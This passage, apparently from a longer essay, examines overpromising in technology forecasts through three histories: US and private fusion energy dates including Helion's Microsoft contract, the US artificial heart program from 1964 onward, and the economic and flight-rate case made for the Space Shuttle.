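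It is harder to say whether the plan's physics would have held, because nobody built the experiments that would have tested it, but there are three reasons for concern. The planners intended to start the ignition machine in 1979, two years before TFTR was to switch on, so its designers would have had no results from a plasma burning real fusion fuel. Each later machine was to begin in the year its predecessor was finished, leaving no time to learn from it. And physicists in the 1990s, who knew much more than designers in 1979 would have, were still unsure how a much larger tokamak would behave. Late in the design of ITER, an international reactor experiment, advances in tokamak theory raised new technical doubts, which contributed to a delay in deciding whether to build it.

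More money would have produced some of that knowledge sooner. Dean thought physicists would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if the government had built the proposed Compact Ignition Tokamak in the early 1990s. Rowberg, an analyst for Congress with no evident stake in the answer, wrote only that with full funding feasibility "might" have been proven and that "possibly" a demonstration plant could have followed on schedule. He also expected the engineering that comes after feasibility, such as refueling the plasma and removing its ash, to be about as hard as the science. The 1976 planners knew about these problems and listed 21 areas that needed testing, from magnets to tritium handling. The reference case required all of them to go fairly well.

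Logic III assumed full funding and allowed 22 years from the plan to the reactor, which would have opened in 1998. If every step had taken twice as long as promised, the reactor would have opened in 2020. If every step had taken three times as long, as the laser facility did, it would have opened in 2042. These multiples are rough illustrations, not estimates for tokamaks. But opening in 1998 required finishing four successive machines on schedule, each more ambitious than anything before it, and nothing in the program's funded work suggests that was likely.

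The underfunding defence is also weaker because, after a while, everyone could see that the money was not coming. The advisory panel that recommended the 2025 date in 1990 assumed that the budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by fiscal 1996, but it was $244 million that year. Leaders of laser fusion presented a plan in 1998 for a demonstration plant in the 2020s, and Dean noted that the funds had not come, "as one might have predicted". If the shortfall was predictable, the date was no guide to when fusion power would arrive. Even an honest forecast can mislead people who forget that it depended on funding.

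The search for money shaped the American dates, but mostly not through lies. The earliest reactor dates came from committees that wanted an early date but did not insist on the budget needed to meet it. The 1980 feasibility date is more doubtful, because officials offered it on vague conditions to legislators who were impatient for it.

### Helion's contract with Microsoft

Private investors now have the funding role that Congress used to have, and Helion Energy, a company in Washington state, has set the most ambitious date so far. Most fusion designs use the heat of the reaction to make steam. Helion intends to draw electricity directly from the magnetic effects of an expanding plasma, which it expects to be cheaper.

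Helion (2023) announced in May that it would sell Microsoft electricity from its first power plant, which it expected to be online by 2028 and to produce at least 50 megawatts after a year of building up power. The company said this was much sooner than typical projections. *Microsoft agrees to buy power from a Sam Altman–backed nuclear fusion startup* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Helion would pay a financial penalty if it failed to deliver. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had invested $375 million in the company. NEI Magazine reported that the head of the Fusion Industry Association called the date "aggressive" but thought Helion had a strong plan.

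A penalty makes a promised date more credible. It could even make the date a costly signal, meaning a promise too expensive for a company that did not believe it. That depends on what triggers the penalty and on its size, which the companies have not made public. Helion has raised $1.5 billion since 2013, with the help of its bold dates, and investors valued it at $15.5 billion in 2026. A penalty of a few million dollars would hardly discourage a company in that position from naming an early year, but one of several hundred million might.

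The trigger now looks weaker than the announcement suggested. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company had removed from its website a prediction that its Orion plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. The new text promised "initial operations" in 2028 without defining them. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach 50 megawatts that year. Siebens said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that means supplying any electricity, and both companies declined to comment.

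Helion's delay is modest so far. The company always allowed a year to build up to 50 megawatts, so a plant that came online at the end of 2028 would have reached full power at the end of 2029. Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the target was the end of 2030. Helion has changed its definition of success more than its schedule. It once said that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity, meaning more than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. It now aims to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which would require converting only a little fusion energy into current. Helion said the term "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion, although Neuhauser notes that fusion developers commonly use it.

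Two academic papers in 2026 raised more basic doubts. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed wrong by orders of magnitude. Nicolas admitted that he tends to be pessimistic about every fusion company. Karl Lackner, a German physicist, questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's ions can stay much hotter than the surrounding electrons. Helion replied that its design recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and that it can complete both fusion and energy recovery before the ions cool. Helion shares less about its research than its competitors do, so outsiders have trouble judging the reply.

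All of this could have happened without anyone at Helion lying. Nearly every other developer has aimed for the 2030s at the earliest, so Helion may be like the winner among the ten honest bidders, with investors choosing instead of a funder.

The delay has not yet hurt Helion's fundraising. The company raised $465 million in June 2026, and Stiffler (2026), in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*, reported another $35 million on 15 September, a week after Neuhauser's article. Investors may well have agreed to that sum earlier. In November, chief executive David Kirtley asked for an extended tax credit for clean manufacturing and more government support for the semiconductors Helion needs. Like the conditional forecasts of the 1970s, the 2030 date depends partly on public money.

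### Other start-ups and John Holdren's criticism

Most other private companies' target dates are too far off to judge. Romero Talamás counted more than 50 private fusion companies, most of them less than ten years old. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) cites an industry report in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. In late 2026 many firms were still at the experimental stage. Pacific Fusion, for example, had recently broken ground on a test facility in New Mexico, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

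The fusion deadlines that have passed so far were for test machines, and some were missed. A 2021 article collected by Takeda and colleagues described a demonstration machine that General Fusion, a Canadian company, planned to start in England in 2025, with reactors for sale in the early 2030s. The machine was not running by the end of 2025. Missing a test date gives reason to doubt the commercial date, because the commercial reactor has to wait for the test results. A start-up that keeps its commercial date after such a miss is promising to do the remaining work faster.

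The most prominent critic of these promises is John Holdren, who was President Obama's science adviser. In the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), he wrote that he would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He argued that a good deal of venture capital was going to early commercial schemes with "no chance of success", and feared that premature investment would lock in dead-end approaches and delay fusion.

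The best tokamak run to date, at JET in late 2023, averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power for six seconds, about a third of the heat put into the plasma. Four fifths of fusion energy leaves as neutrons, which a plant could convert to electricity at no more than 50 percent efficiency. If the rest were converted at about 90 percent, the run would have yielded roughly 7 megawatts of electricity. The machine drew about 500, so it fell short of breaking even on electricity by a factor of about 70. The gap would be smaller for a new plant, because JET's old copper magnets consumed a great deal of power and newer designs use superconducting ones. But a commercial plant would also have to produce several times as much electricity as it used, and run nearly all the time.

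Laser fusion is further from a working power plant. The energy from the National Ignition Facility's best shot, in April 2025, would have generated about an eightieth of the electricity the shot used. The facility manages two shots on a good day, but a power plant would need about ten a second. Each fuel pellet cost around $10,000 when Holdren last checked, and a plant could afford only a few cents for each. Any reactor burning deuterium and tritium would also have to produce its own tritium, which hardly exists in nature, and withstand neutrons that weaken its structure and make its metals radioactive.

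Holdren comes closer than most to being the informed outsider that the tests for overpromising require. He trained in plasma physics, worked on fusion for decades and gave up all fusion consulting in 1994. He has also supported the field, chairing a presidential panel that recommended bigger fusion budgets in 1997. However, he acknowledges that he has not followed the science closely since January 2017, and most of the start-ups appeared after that. His analysis addresses the mainstream fuel, so it applies only indirectly to Helion, whose plans rely on different physics, though he thinks reactors that avoid tritium will come much later, if at all.

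### Have dates shortened as private money arrived?

To measure how expectations had changed, Takeda and colleagues searched for publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned how far away fusion was, and found 45. They concluded that fusion was expected to be 19.3 years away 30 years ago, 28.3 years away 20 years ago, 27.8 years away ten years ago, and 17.8 years away now. They took this as proof that the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away is technically wrong.

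These four numbers are points on a curve that the researchers fitted to the quotations about a first power plant, not averages. Only one of those 23 quotations dates from before 2000, so the figure of 19.3 years for the early 1990s rests almost entirely on a single remark from 1989, that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". Officials at the time were much more pessimistic. In 1990 the advisory panel recommended the 2025 target, which was 35 years off, while the fitted curve for that year puts a first plant only about 17 years away. The review includes this target, but as a 20-year forecast made in 2005, because it took the date from a historical article by Dean.

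Straight lines fitted to the same data explain less than 8 percent of the variation and are not statistically significant, for either first plants or commercial ones. The curves fit better, explaining 34 and 45 percent, but a few outliers can change a curve's shape, and this collection has many. About a dozen of the entries are versions of the joke. A 2011 book written to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away counts as a forecast of 50 years. The researchers argued that people who repeat such a number probably share the feeling behind it, which can't be true of someone who repeats it to refute it. Most versions of the joke in the collection up to 2011 say 50 years, and those from 2018 onwards say 30, so part of the apparent progress towards commercial fusion comes from a change in how people tell the joke.

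Takeda is also an interested party, as co-founder and chief strategist of Kyoto Fusioneering, a Japanese fusion start-up. The paper acknowledges that statements about how far away fusion is often reflect bias and opinion rather than scientific assessment. Every quotation has been published, so others can check the coding. Takeda has since given Gizmodo a warning unflattering to the industry, that society may now expect fusion within ten years, before the industrial foundations are ready.

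The quotations are still useful without the curves. Those from 2000 to 2012 put a first plant about 29 years away on average, and those from 2020 to 2022 about 19. Large amounts of private money arrived between the two periods, so the predicted wait did shorten as funding grew. Part of that link is automatic, because some of the later quotations repeat the targets of companies that had entered the record.

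Public bodies also named earlier dates. By 2021 the US National Academies wanted a pilot plant running between 2035 and 2040, and Britain planned a government-backed plant by 2040. Real technical progress, competition from start-ups or the wish to share in a wave of investment could each have prompted the change. Takeda and colleagues did not claim to know whether private companies had sped up progress or were merely benefiting from the optimism, and their curves show expectations starting to improve in the 2000s, before most of the companies existed.

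Europe's main public fusion program is a useful comparison because it does not depend on venture capital. Its 2012 roadmap scheduled a demonstration plant to be operating by 2050. A 2019 account of the same roadmap gave an expected start in the 2050s.

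## The artificial heart

An artificial heart is a mechanical pump that does the work of a failing heart. A total artificial heart replaces the organ, whereas a ventricular assist device is a smaller pump that helps the patient's own heart, usually the left side. The American government began funding research on both in 1964, and its first target date for a total replacement was 1970. The case is a useful companion to fusion because surviving private letters show that the head of the agency asking for the money had doubts.

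### Asking Congress for a program

In 1963 prominent researchers told Congress that they could develop an artificial heart if more money were available, particularly for bioengineering. According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart Program* (1991), the director of the National Heart Institute convened an advisory group the next year. Its members included leading investigators in the field, who stood to receive some of the money. The group urged the institute to hurry and to use development contracts, which pay firms to produce something the government has specified, instead of relying on ordinary research grants.

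Ralph Knutti, the institute's director, described the lobbying in a letter (National Institutes of Health, 1964). He had told the House and Senate appropriations subcommittees about the artificial heart in 1963, and outside witnesses had stressed it too. They all did so again in 1964 and asked for money to start a program. The surgeon Michael DeBakey, the artificial heart's most influential advocate, had just asked a Senate committee for a million dollars to study the engineering problem as a whole. Knutti also admitted that his staff were "novices" at managing development contracts, and wrote that senior officials at NASA and the AEC had decided against doing the study for him.

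Congress approved $581,000 in 1964, and the institute hired six companies to analyse the technical problems and the need for the device.

### Where the 1970 date came from

DeBakey expected success in as few as three years and no more than ten, according to *The Artificial Heart*, Lubeck and Bunker's 1982 case study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. By early 1965 the program had a five-year plan that allowed one year to assess the state of the art, one to design and develop the system, two to build prototypes, and one to test the model and set standards for mass production. Congress asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Heart Institute's parent agency, how much extra money it would need, and NIH requested $40 million for fiscal 1965 to 1968.

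Historians give slightly different versions of the target. The National Library of Medicine's *Directing the Artificial Heart Program at NIH, 1972-1974* describes an NIH master plan that called for prototypes by the fall of 1969 and specifications for mass production by 1970, a timetable it calls "wildly optimistic". Caplan and Zink, in *Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices*, cite the historian Barton Bernstein, a critic of the program, for the more modest goal of testing a total artificial heart in a human by Valentine's Day 1970. Scientific American's *The Artificial Heart* gives 1972 as the target for a fully functional heart. The best-supported year is 1970, because it matches a five-year plan drawn up in early 1965.

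By the time the six companies' summary report came out in 1966, the plan already ran to 1970, so that date cannot have been based on their findings.

The plan also had a problem that anyone could have noticed at the time. Lubeck and Bunker pointed out that to show a mechanical heart was reliable, engineers would have to run it for at least as long as it was supposed to last, and perhaps twice as long. Engineers can age electronic parts faster by heating them, but they can't do the same with a pump full of blood. A year of testing could show at most that a heart lasted a year, and designers were hoping for several.

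The planners could also have judged their schedule by the pacemaker, a far simpler device that surgeons had been implanting since about 1960. Manufacturers had predicted that its batteries would run it for five years, but in the first three years of use the average system lasted about six months. Pacemakers did not last five years until 1975, when lithium batteries were introduced. Advocates of the artificial heart nevertheless took the pacemaker as a reason for optimism because it had saved lives, although this had little to do with the schedule.

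### Who believed the date

James Shannon, the director of NIH, had said publicly that a full-scale effort to build an artificial heart was premature. In 1966 he wrote to the Surgeon General and the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare that total replacement of the heart was not feasible at the time. He thought that concentrating money on it would hold back other ways of reducing deaths from heart disease. NIH had asked Congress for $40 million in 1965 and was still working to a timetable that ended in 1970. The National Library of Medicine, however, describes Shannon as publicly supportive of the initiative.

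Shannon was trying to spend less on the artificial heart, although the gap between NIH's official schedule and his own opinion could suggest strategic misrepresentation. In 1967 he persuaded Congress that NIH could develop the device for less than the $10 million a year the program was then receiving. He also renamed the program to include heart attacks and let some of its money go to other cardiovascular research. If he still held the opinion he had given the Surgeon General, he gave Congress a more hopeful view than his own so that he could use the money elsewhere. He may also have changed his mind, or been thinking of a more modest device.

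Other advocates were almost certainly sincere. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, worked in a different field and had no heart laboratory to fund. Lederberg (1965), in *Engineering Development of the Mechanical Heart-Pump*, told the appropriations committees that it was "difficult to point to any fundamental reasons" why engineers could not design a useful pump at once. He gave them no date, but he compared the problem to orbiting a satellite and said that cancer research, by contrast, still lacked the basic science for such an effort. He was right to consider whether the necessary knowledge existed, but he wrongly concluded that it did.

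Lederberg (1965) explained in a covering letter to Congressman John Fogarty that Knutti had telephoned to ask for the statement. Lederberg had already been urging what the institute was now proposing. The committees therefore heard from a sincere outsider chosen by the people asking for money, and were less likely to hear from one with doubts. A funder can end up with optimistic witnesses the same way it ends up with optimistic bids.

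Lederberg held this view for a long time. In *The "Heart Gap" Will Cause Soul-Ache*, Lederberg (1966) told Washington Post readers that the artificial heart was moving "inevitably" towards practical use, however discouraging the early trials. In a letter to Bernstein 13 years later, Lederberg (1979) still found it hard to believe that a concentrated effort could not overcome the technical obstacles. People rarely repeat a claim made to win funding in private, long after the funding has been granted, which suggests that he believed it.

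The advocates believed that money buys speed largely because of the space program, which was then on its way to the moon. The Heart Institute's advisory council thought the remaining problems were largely engineering, and that NIH could approach them as NASA did. Clarence Dennis, a surgeon who took over the artificial heart program in 1972, concluded that this was its most important mistake. Dennis wrote that systems engineering works well when the basic science is already established, but that nobody understood well enough how blood reacts to artificial surfaces, or how to make a plastic that blood would tolerate. The science behind the space program, by contrast, had been mostly done.

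### The money that followed

The Heart Institute's contracts for the program grew from about $581,000 in fiscal 1964 to $8.6 million in fiscal 1967. Over the four years covered by NIH's $40 million request, they totaled $20.6 million, or about half. A defender could therefore say, as with fusion, that the 1970 date depended on the program getting the full amount requested, which it did not.

Lack of money is a weaker excuse for the artificial heart program. Dennis found that six to eight people were supervising more than 100 contracts. Dennis also found that they awarded and renewed expensive contracts with only token reviews, and had ended cheaper studies of essential physiology. Firms competing for contracts did not share results, so they duplicated one another's work. Doubling the budget of a program run this way would probably have bought more hardware but not much more knowledge. Spending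 more on blood and polymer research might have helped, but the plan assumed that such research was unnecessary.

According to the Associated Press (2019), DeBakey's team at Baylor had put a prototype into several calves by 1968, and none had lived longer than 40 hours. DeBakey thought it needed more work before anyone tried it in a patient. On 4 April 1969 his colleague and rival Denton Cooley tried it anyway, in a dying man named Haskell Karp. The device, driven by compressed air from a bedside console, kept Karp alive for 64 hours until a transplant, and he died 32 hours after that. Cooley had thus tested a total artificial heart in a person ten months before Valentine's Day 1970. Nobody counts this as meeting the target, because most of the machinery was outside the body and Cooley meant it only as a stopgap, but it shows that whether a forecast was met can depend on conditions it left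 unstated.

DeBakey was in Washington that day. In *Dr. DeBakey's statement to Executive Committee*, he said he had gone to a meeting of the Heart Institute's artificial heart advisory committee, of which he was a member. *With "Real Momentum," Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* (Bagley, 2026) says DeBakey was there to seek more funding. Both may be true. DeBakey had chaired the presidential commission that in 1964 recommended developing the artificial heart. He had also asked Congress for the money and built the devices.

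The program faced no visible penalty for missing the deadline. Its contracts came to $9.3 million in fiscal 1970, $9.2 million in 1971 and $10.6 million in 1972.

### The nuclear-powered heart

A fully implantable artificial heart needs a power source that also fits inside the body. Batteries of the time had to be recharged several times a day and replaced every two years. A capsule of plutonium-238 gives off heat for decades, and a small engine could use that heat to drive the pump. In 1967 the Heart Institute and the AEC jointly paid four companies to study the idea. All four reported that there were enough potential patients to justify a large research effort and that nuclear power was the only solution for a fully implantable device, and all four then won development contracts. *Negotiating Risk* (McKellar 2013), the fullest history of the program, also quotes William Mott, who ran the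 AEC's side, as saying that his staff were always looking for "new problems to match with our solutions".

The two agencies soon quarrelled over who was in charge and ended up with separate programs. In February 1972 John Norman, a surgeon at Harvard, implanted the Heart Institute's nuclear-powered assist pump in a calf, where it ran for eight hours. The institute announced the result in a press release, and newspapers across the country ran the story on their front pages. Lowell Harmison, who headed the institute's program, issued a 63-page report on its "substantial progress".

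According to the Harvard Crimson's *Medical School Team Successfully Implants Nuclear Powered*, Harmison also gave a new date, saying that the nuclear heart would be ready for consideration for human testing at the end of the decade. In its Washington press release, the institute said only that it might decide in three and a half or four years whether to develop a version for patients. The statements are compatible, but the press release committed the institute to much less.

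AEC researchers were furious. One anonymous critic, possibly Mott, called the institute's announcement "full of deceit" and said its purpose was to get money from Congress. Mott called it technological charlatanism. These critics knew the field better than almost anyone, but they were competing for the same funds and feared the announcement would threaten their own funding. McKellar, who had no such stake, also concluded that Harmison had exaggerated, and noted that Harmison had helped develop the device he was promoting. The institute then admitted that the engine overheated and that blood clotted in the pump.

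This claim looks more like overpromising to win funding than any other in the artificial heart's history. If that was the aim, it failed, as the institute's contracts fell to $9.9 million in fiscal 1973 and $8.0 million in 1974. By late 1974 Dennis counted $14.3 million in contracts for the institute's nuclear heart, compared with $3.5 million for the AEC's main contract with Westinghouse. The AEC and its successors eventually spent about $17 million.

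In 1973 a panel of mostly non-scientists appointed by the institute advised against putting plutonium into patients until researchers could show that it posed no significant risk to other people. A patient's spouse could have received up to 9 rem of radiation a year, when the limit for the public was 0.5. The institute dropped the project, and the AEC began winding down its own, which ended by 1977. McKellar blames political and social worries about risk for the failure. Those worries certainly ended the funding, but researchers would probably have missed the deadline at the end of the decade anyway. Norman's 15 calves had survived less than two days on average, and the AEC's heart never ran on plutonium inside an animal.

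### Barney Clark and the private investors

After 1974 the Heart Institute put most of its effort into assist devices. By 1978 it had only four contracts for total artificial hearts, worth a total of $1 million. Willem Kolff, who had invented the artificial kidney and led the AEC's pump research at the University of Utah, looked for private money instead. In 1976 he and some colleagues founded Kolff Medical Associates. According to Caplan and Zink, they had to create a marketing program for their heart to interest investors.

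In December 1982 the surgeon William DeVries implanted the company's Jarvik-7 in Barney Clark, a retired dentist with end-stage heart disease. Its designer, Robert Jarvik, said in a television broadcast collected by Retro Report that the heart would serve "a very large number of patients" whom transplants could not reach. The advocates were now promising a large market rather than a date. Clark lived for 112 days, attached to a compressor the size of a refrigerator. He suffered convulsions, cognitive problems and kidney failure, and asked the doctors more than once to turn the heart off, but the team called the experiment a success.

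Four more patients received the Jarvik-7 as a permanent heart over the next few years. The longest-surviving, William Schroeder, lived 620 days and had four strokes. In 1990 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew permission to use it. McKellar attributes the withdrawal to deficiencies in the company's record-keeping (*Atomic hearts*, 2016).

The publicity did not settle whether the government should pay for a heart that would fit entirely inside the body. In 1985 a working group of the renamed National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute urged the institute to resume work on such a heart. In January 1988 the institute awarded contracts worth more than $22 million to four research groups.

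### The funding fight of 1988

Four months later the institute's director, Claude Lenfant, announced that it would suspend the funding in September. He explained that assist devices were nearly ready for testing in people and the institute couldn't afford both. The medical histories of DeVries's four patients, which DeVries had just published, also influenced the decision. Lenfant also thought a total artificial heart was at least ten years away and might help relatively few people at great cost. The *New York Times* called the artificial heart the Dracula of medical technology and declared the federal project dead.

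Senators Orrin Hatch of Utah and Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts led the campaign to restore the funding. Hatch was the senior Republican on the committee that authorized NIH's programs, Kennedy was its chairman, and two of the four contractors were in their states. Hatch drafted a bill that would have made NIH fulfil existing contracts before starting new programs and barred it from cutting any existing program by more than 10 percent. NIH then restored the money. In the Institute of Medicine's account, the pressure and the draft bill were enough to make NIH do so, though people sometimes describe this as Congress reversing the cut.

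The senators had an argument on the merits, because the advisory council that approved Lenfant's decision had also appealed for more money to continue the work. As far as the record shows, their campaign did not offer a new or earlier date. The program kept its funding even though the official in charge had just said that the device was at least a decade away. In the fusion program, a similar admission in 1984 came just before a budget cut. The artificial heart had signed contracts and the support of two well-placed senators, which seem to have helped it more than a near date would have.

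### Later forecasts

The predicted wait for an artificial heart did not stay constant, as it does in the joke about fusion. It mostly got longer.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast for a total artificial heart | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | NIH planners | Ready for mass production by 1970 | 5 |
| 1972 | Lowell Harmison | Nuclear heart ready for consideration for human testing at the end of the decade | About 8 |
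| About 1980 | Yuki Nosé, Cleveland Clinic | Possibly available in 1986 | 6 |
| About 1980 | Some other contractors | Perhaps not ready until 2000 | 20 |
| 1988 | Claude Lenfant | At least ten years away | 10 or more |
| 1991 | Institute of Medicine committee | Available by around 2005 | 14 |

*The forecasts refer to different stages of development, so the comparison is rough.*

The contractors who expected a date around 2000 were not necessarily more disinterested than Nosé. Lubeck and Bunker reported that contractors thought the earlier dates optimistic "given present funding". Manufacturers of assist devices likewise warned that even a six-year estimate might be too hopeful unless the government spent more. A late date can also be part of a request for money if it comes with an offer to finish sooner. A distant date also suited Lenfant, who wanted to spend the money on something else.

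The Institute of Medicine's committee evaluated the program at the Heart Institute's request and recommended continued funding. In July 2001 surgeons implanted the first fully internal artificial heart, the AbioCor, made by Abiomed, one of the contractors whose funding Lenfant had tried to stop. Fourteen very ill patients received it in a trial that ran until 2004. They survived for more than four months on average, compared with the few weeks expected without it, and all of them died. In 2006 the FDA approved it for patients who could not have a transplant and had about a month to live, as Nabel and Zerhouni announced in *FDA Approval of First Totally Implanted Permanent Artificial Heart*. The approval came only a year or so after the committee's date, but the device was not the reliable heart that the committee had in mind.

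The plan allowed five years from early 1965 to produce a heart ready for mass production, but the first fully internal heart took about 36 years to reach a patient. The schedule ratio is therefore at least 7, compared with 3 for ignition in laser fusion. The ratio for a heart that can be mass-produced and relied on for years is still rising, because that goal has not been met.

### The position in 2026

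Assist devices did much better, although they never had a famous deadline. The FDA approved one, the HeartMate, in 1994, and tens of thousands of patients have since received newer versions. Some have lived more than ten years on a single pump. A 1969 task force had called the devices a promising area of research. Shannon's doubts about total replacement now look sound.

No total artificial heart is in regular use as a permanent replacement. The SynCardia, a descendant of the Jarvik-7, is approved only to keep patients alive until a transplant. Nearly 2,000 people have received some version of it. In a ten-year study, 79 percent of patients with the device survived to transplant, compared with 46 percent of a control group. The device still runs on compressed air pumped from outside the body through hoses that can let in infection.

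The main hope for a permanent artificial heart is the BiVACOR, which moves blood with a single spinning rotor held in place by magnets. Five Americans received it in a first trial, all as a bridge to transplant, and the FDA has allowed another 15. In Australia, one patient lived with it for more than 100 days before a transplant, and two others died of bleeding in the brain. An independent review attributed the bleeding to how their blood pressure and blood thinners were managed, not to the device. William Cohn, the company's chief medical officer, told Bagley that it could become better than a transplant. Cohn also said there is no reason it shouldn't last indefinitely, since the rotor never touches anything. He may be right, but testing that will take years, as it would have in 1965.

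## The Space Shuttle and later NASA programs

Advocates of the artificial heart took NASA as proof that more money could speed up a program, and in the 1960s NASA was on schedule to land people on the moon. Its big programs since then have mostly run late. The Space Shuttle, a partly reusable spacecraft that flew between 1981 and 2011, is the most useful of these for studying overpromising. NASA's most important promise about the Shuttle was a flight rate rather than a date, because it looked affordable only if it flew about every two weeks.

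### The economic case

In May 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, proposed capping NASA's spending at $3.2 billion a year for the next five years. George Low, the agency's deputy administrator, responded with a plan in which the Shuttle would never take more than a billion dollars a year. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) quotes Low's later remark that no other approach could have convinced the budget office. The limit ruled out the fully reusable version that NASA wanted, whose piloted booster would have flown home after each launch. That version would have cost an estimated $12.8 billion to develop and equip. NASA turned instead to designs that threw away the fuel tank, which were cheaper to develop but more expensive to fly.

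The budget office also wanted evidence that the Shuttle was worth the money. According to Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011), NASA enlisted economists to make the case. It hired the consulting firm Mathematica, whose results appeared in Heiss and Morgenstern's *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (1972). The report is dated a few weeks after President Nixon approved the Shuttle, but NASA had been using the economists' earlier findings since May 1971.

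Heiss and Morgenstern compared the cost of flying the same missions from 1979 to 1990 on throwaway rockets and on the Shuttle. They included a reusable "space tug" that would carry satellites from the Shuttle to higher orbits. One list of missions required 514 Shuttle flights, or 43 a year, and a longer list with more military missions required 624. They concluded that the Shuttle was economically justified and would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year.

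| | Improved throwaway rockets | Shuttle and tug |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and building the launch vehicles | $2.0 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Launches | $8.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Satellites and other payloads | $29.0 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Total | $39.7 billion | $34.7 billion |

*Costs of the 514-flight program in 1970 dollars, before discounting. Rounded figures may not add up.*

The Shuttle came out $5 billion cheaper, but all of that saving came from the satellites. Launches alone would have cost about $1.5 billion more by Shuttle than by improved rockets, even at 43 flights a year. The Shuttle had to make up the difference by bringing satellites back for repair and reuse, at an expected 39 percent of the price of new ones. Heiss and Morgenstern openly called this reuse the major economic potential of the system. NASA never built the tug, and Shuttle crews seldom brought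 satellites back.

### What the flight rate did to the price

Much of the cost of a program like this hardly depends on how often it flies. NASA has to pay for the launch sites, repair crews and engineers regardless, so the average cost per flight falls as the number of flights rises. Heiss and Morgenstern expected launches to cost $4.8 billion over twelve years, or about $400 million a year. Suppose NASA had to spend this amount every year however often the Shuttle flew.

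| Flights | Launch cost per flight | Share of development and fleet | Total per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 514 in 12 years (the promise) | $9 million | $15 million | $24 million |
| 360 in 12 years (break-even) | $13 million | $21 million | $34 million |
| 108 in 12 years (nine a year, the most ever achieved) | $44 million | $69 million | $113 million |
| 135 in 30 years (the actual total) | $89 million | $55 million | $144 million |

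*In 1970 dollars.*

On this assumption a flight cost six times what the promised rate implied, which overstates the increase because some costs, such as a new fuel tank, rise with every flight. But even if all the launch costs had risen in step with the number of flights, the total for the last row would be about $65 million, nearly three times the promise. Improved throwaway rockets would have cost about $21 million for each Shuttle flight they replaced.

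The cost of an extra flight also turned out higher than expected. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* put it at $65 million, excluding fixed costs. That is between $20 million and $25 million in 1970 dollars, compared with $9 million in the economists' figures. The low flight rate therefore explains only part of the error.

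NASA also based its Shuttle prices on the promised rate of more than fifty flights a year, and left out the original cost of research and development. *More, Better, Cheaper*, a chapter of a NASA publication, told customers that the Shuttle would launch satellites for one-third to two-thirds of what existing rockets cost.

### Could anyone have believed it?

The number of flights was a forecast of demand. Heiss and Morgenstern defended it by pointing out that the United States had flown the equivalent of 61 Shuttle flights a year between 1964 and 1969. But those were the peak years of the space race, and each flight used a new rocket. Five reusable Shuttles would have had to make a total of 43 flights a year, so each would have needed to be ready to fly again every six weeks.

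The X-15 rocket plane provided some evidence of how quickly a reusable craft could be readied for another flight. *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes how a modest-sized ground crew serviced it without much trouble. Three X-15s made 198 powered flights between 1959 and 1968, or about seven a year each. The Shuttle's planners needed more than eight a year from each orbiter, which was much larger and more complicated and also had to survive the return from orbit.

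The economists seem to have been sincere. Edward Greenblat, who ran the cost calculations as a young researcher, told Michigan Public that it was "just thrilling" to be so close to the project. The report also states its main condition, that the country must intend to keep flying about as much as it had in the 1960s. But NASA and one of its contractors supplied the list of missions, and the companies hoping to build the Shuttle supplied many of the cost estimates. Heiss and Morgenstern picked the designs that looked best on those estimates, which would have favored designs with optimistic estimates. They tested flight totals between 400 and 650, so even their break-even point fell outside the range they tested.

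NASA's own use of the savings estimates is harder to excuse. In March 1972 it estimated that the Shuttle would save $5.2 billion over 581 flights compared with existing rockets. GAO found that a contractor had also estimated the cost of using improved rockets, which would have reduced the saving to $2.6 billion, but NASA left that estimate out. In April 1973 NASA raised the number of flights to 779 and the saving to about $16 billion. The estimated saving roughly tripled with a third more flights, though some of the increase may reflect a longer period.

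In 2003, Robert Thompson, who had managed the Shuttle program in the 1970s, told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that the economists had found the Shuttle got cheaper the more it flew. He said they had kept adding flights until they reached 40 or 50 a year. No reasonable person had expected so many, he said, and managers had never thought they would exceed 10 or 12. The fuel tank factory could expand to produce at most 24 tanks a year.

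If Thompson remembered correctly, the people running the program privately expected less than half the flights it needed to break even. That would be about as close to proof of strategic misrepresentation as the history of any large technology program offers. But Thompson isn't an ideal witness, because he is an engineer who knows how the program turned out and would like to blame the economists. The economists' main list of missions actually shrank between May 1971 and January 1972, from 736 flights to 624, with the 514-flight version as a more cautious alternative. The size of the tank factory is better evidence, because NASA had to decide on it at the time, and even 24 flights a year fell just short of the lower break-even figure.

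The demand for an economic case probably did as much to produce the forecast flight rate as any one person's dishonesty. Like the British and Australian grant applicants who had to describe the impact of basic research, NASA had to supply a forecast in a particular form, and only a high flight rate could pass the economic test. It is less clear whether the test affected the decision to approve the Shuttle. *The Space Shuttle Decision* describes a president who loved spaceflight and its heroes, and might have approved the Shuttle on a weaker case.

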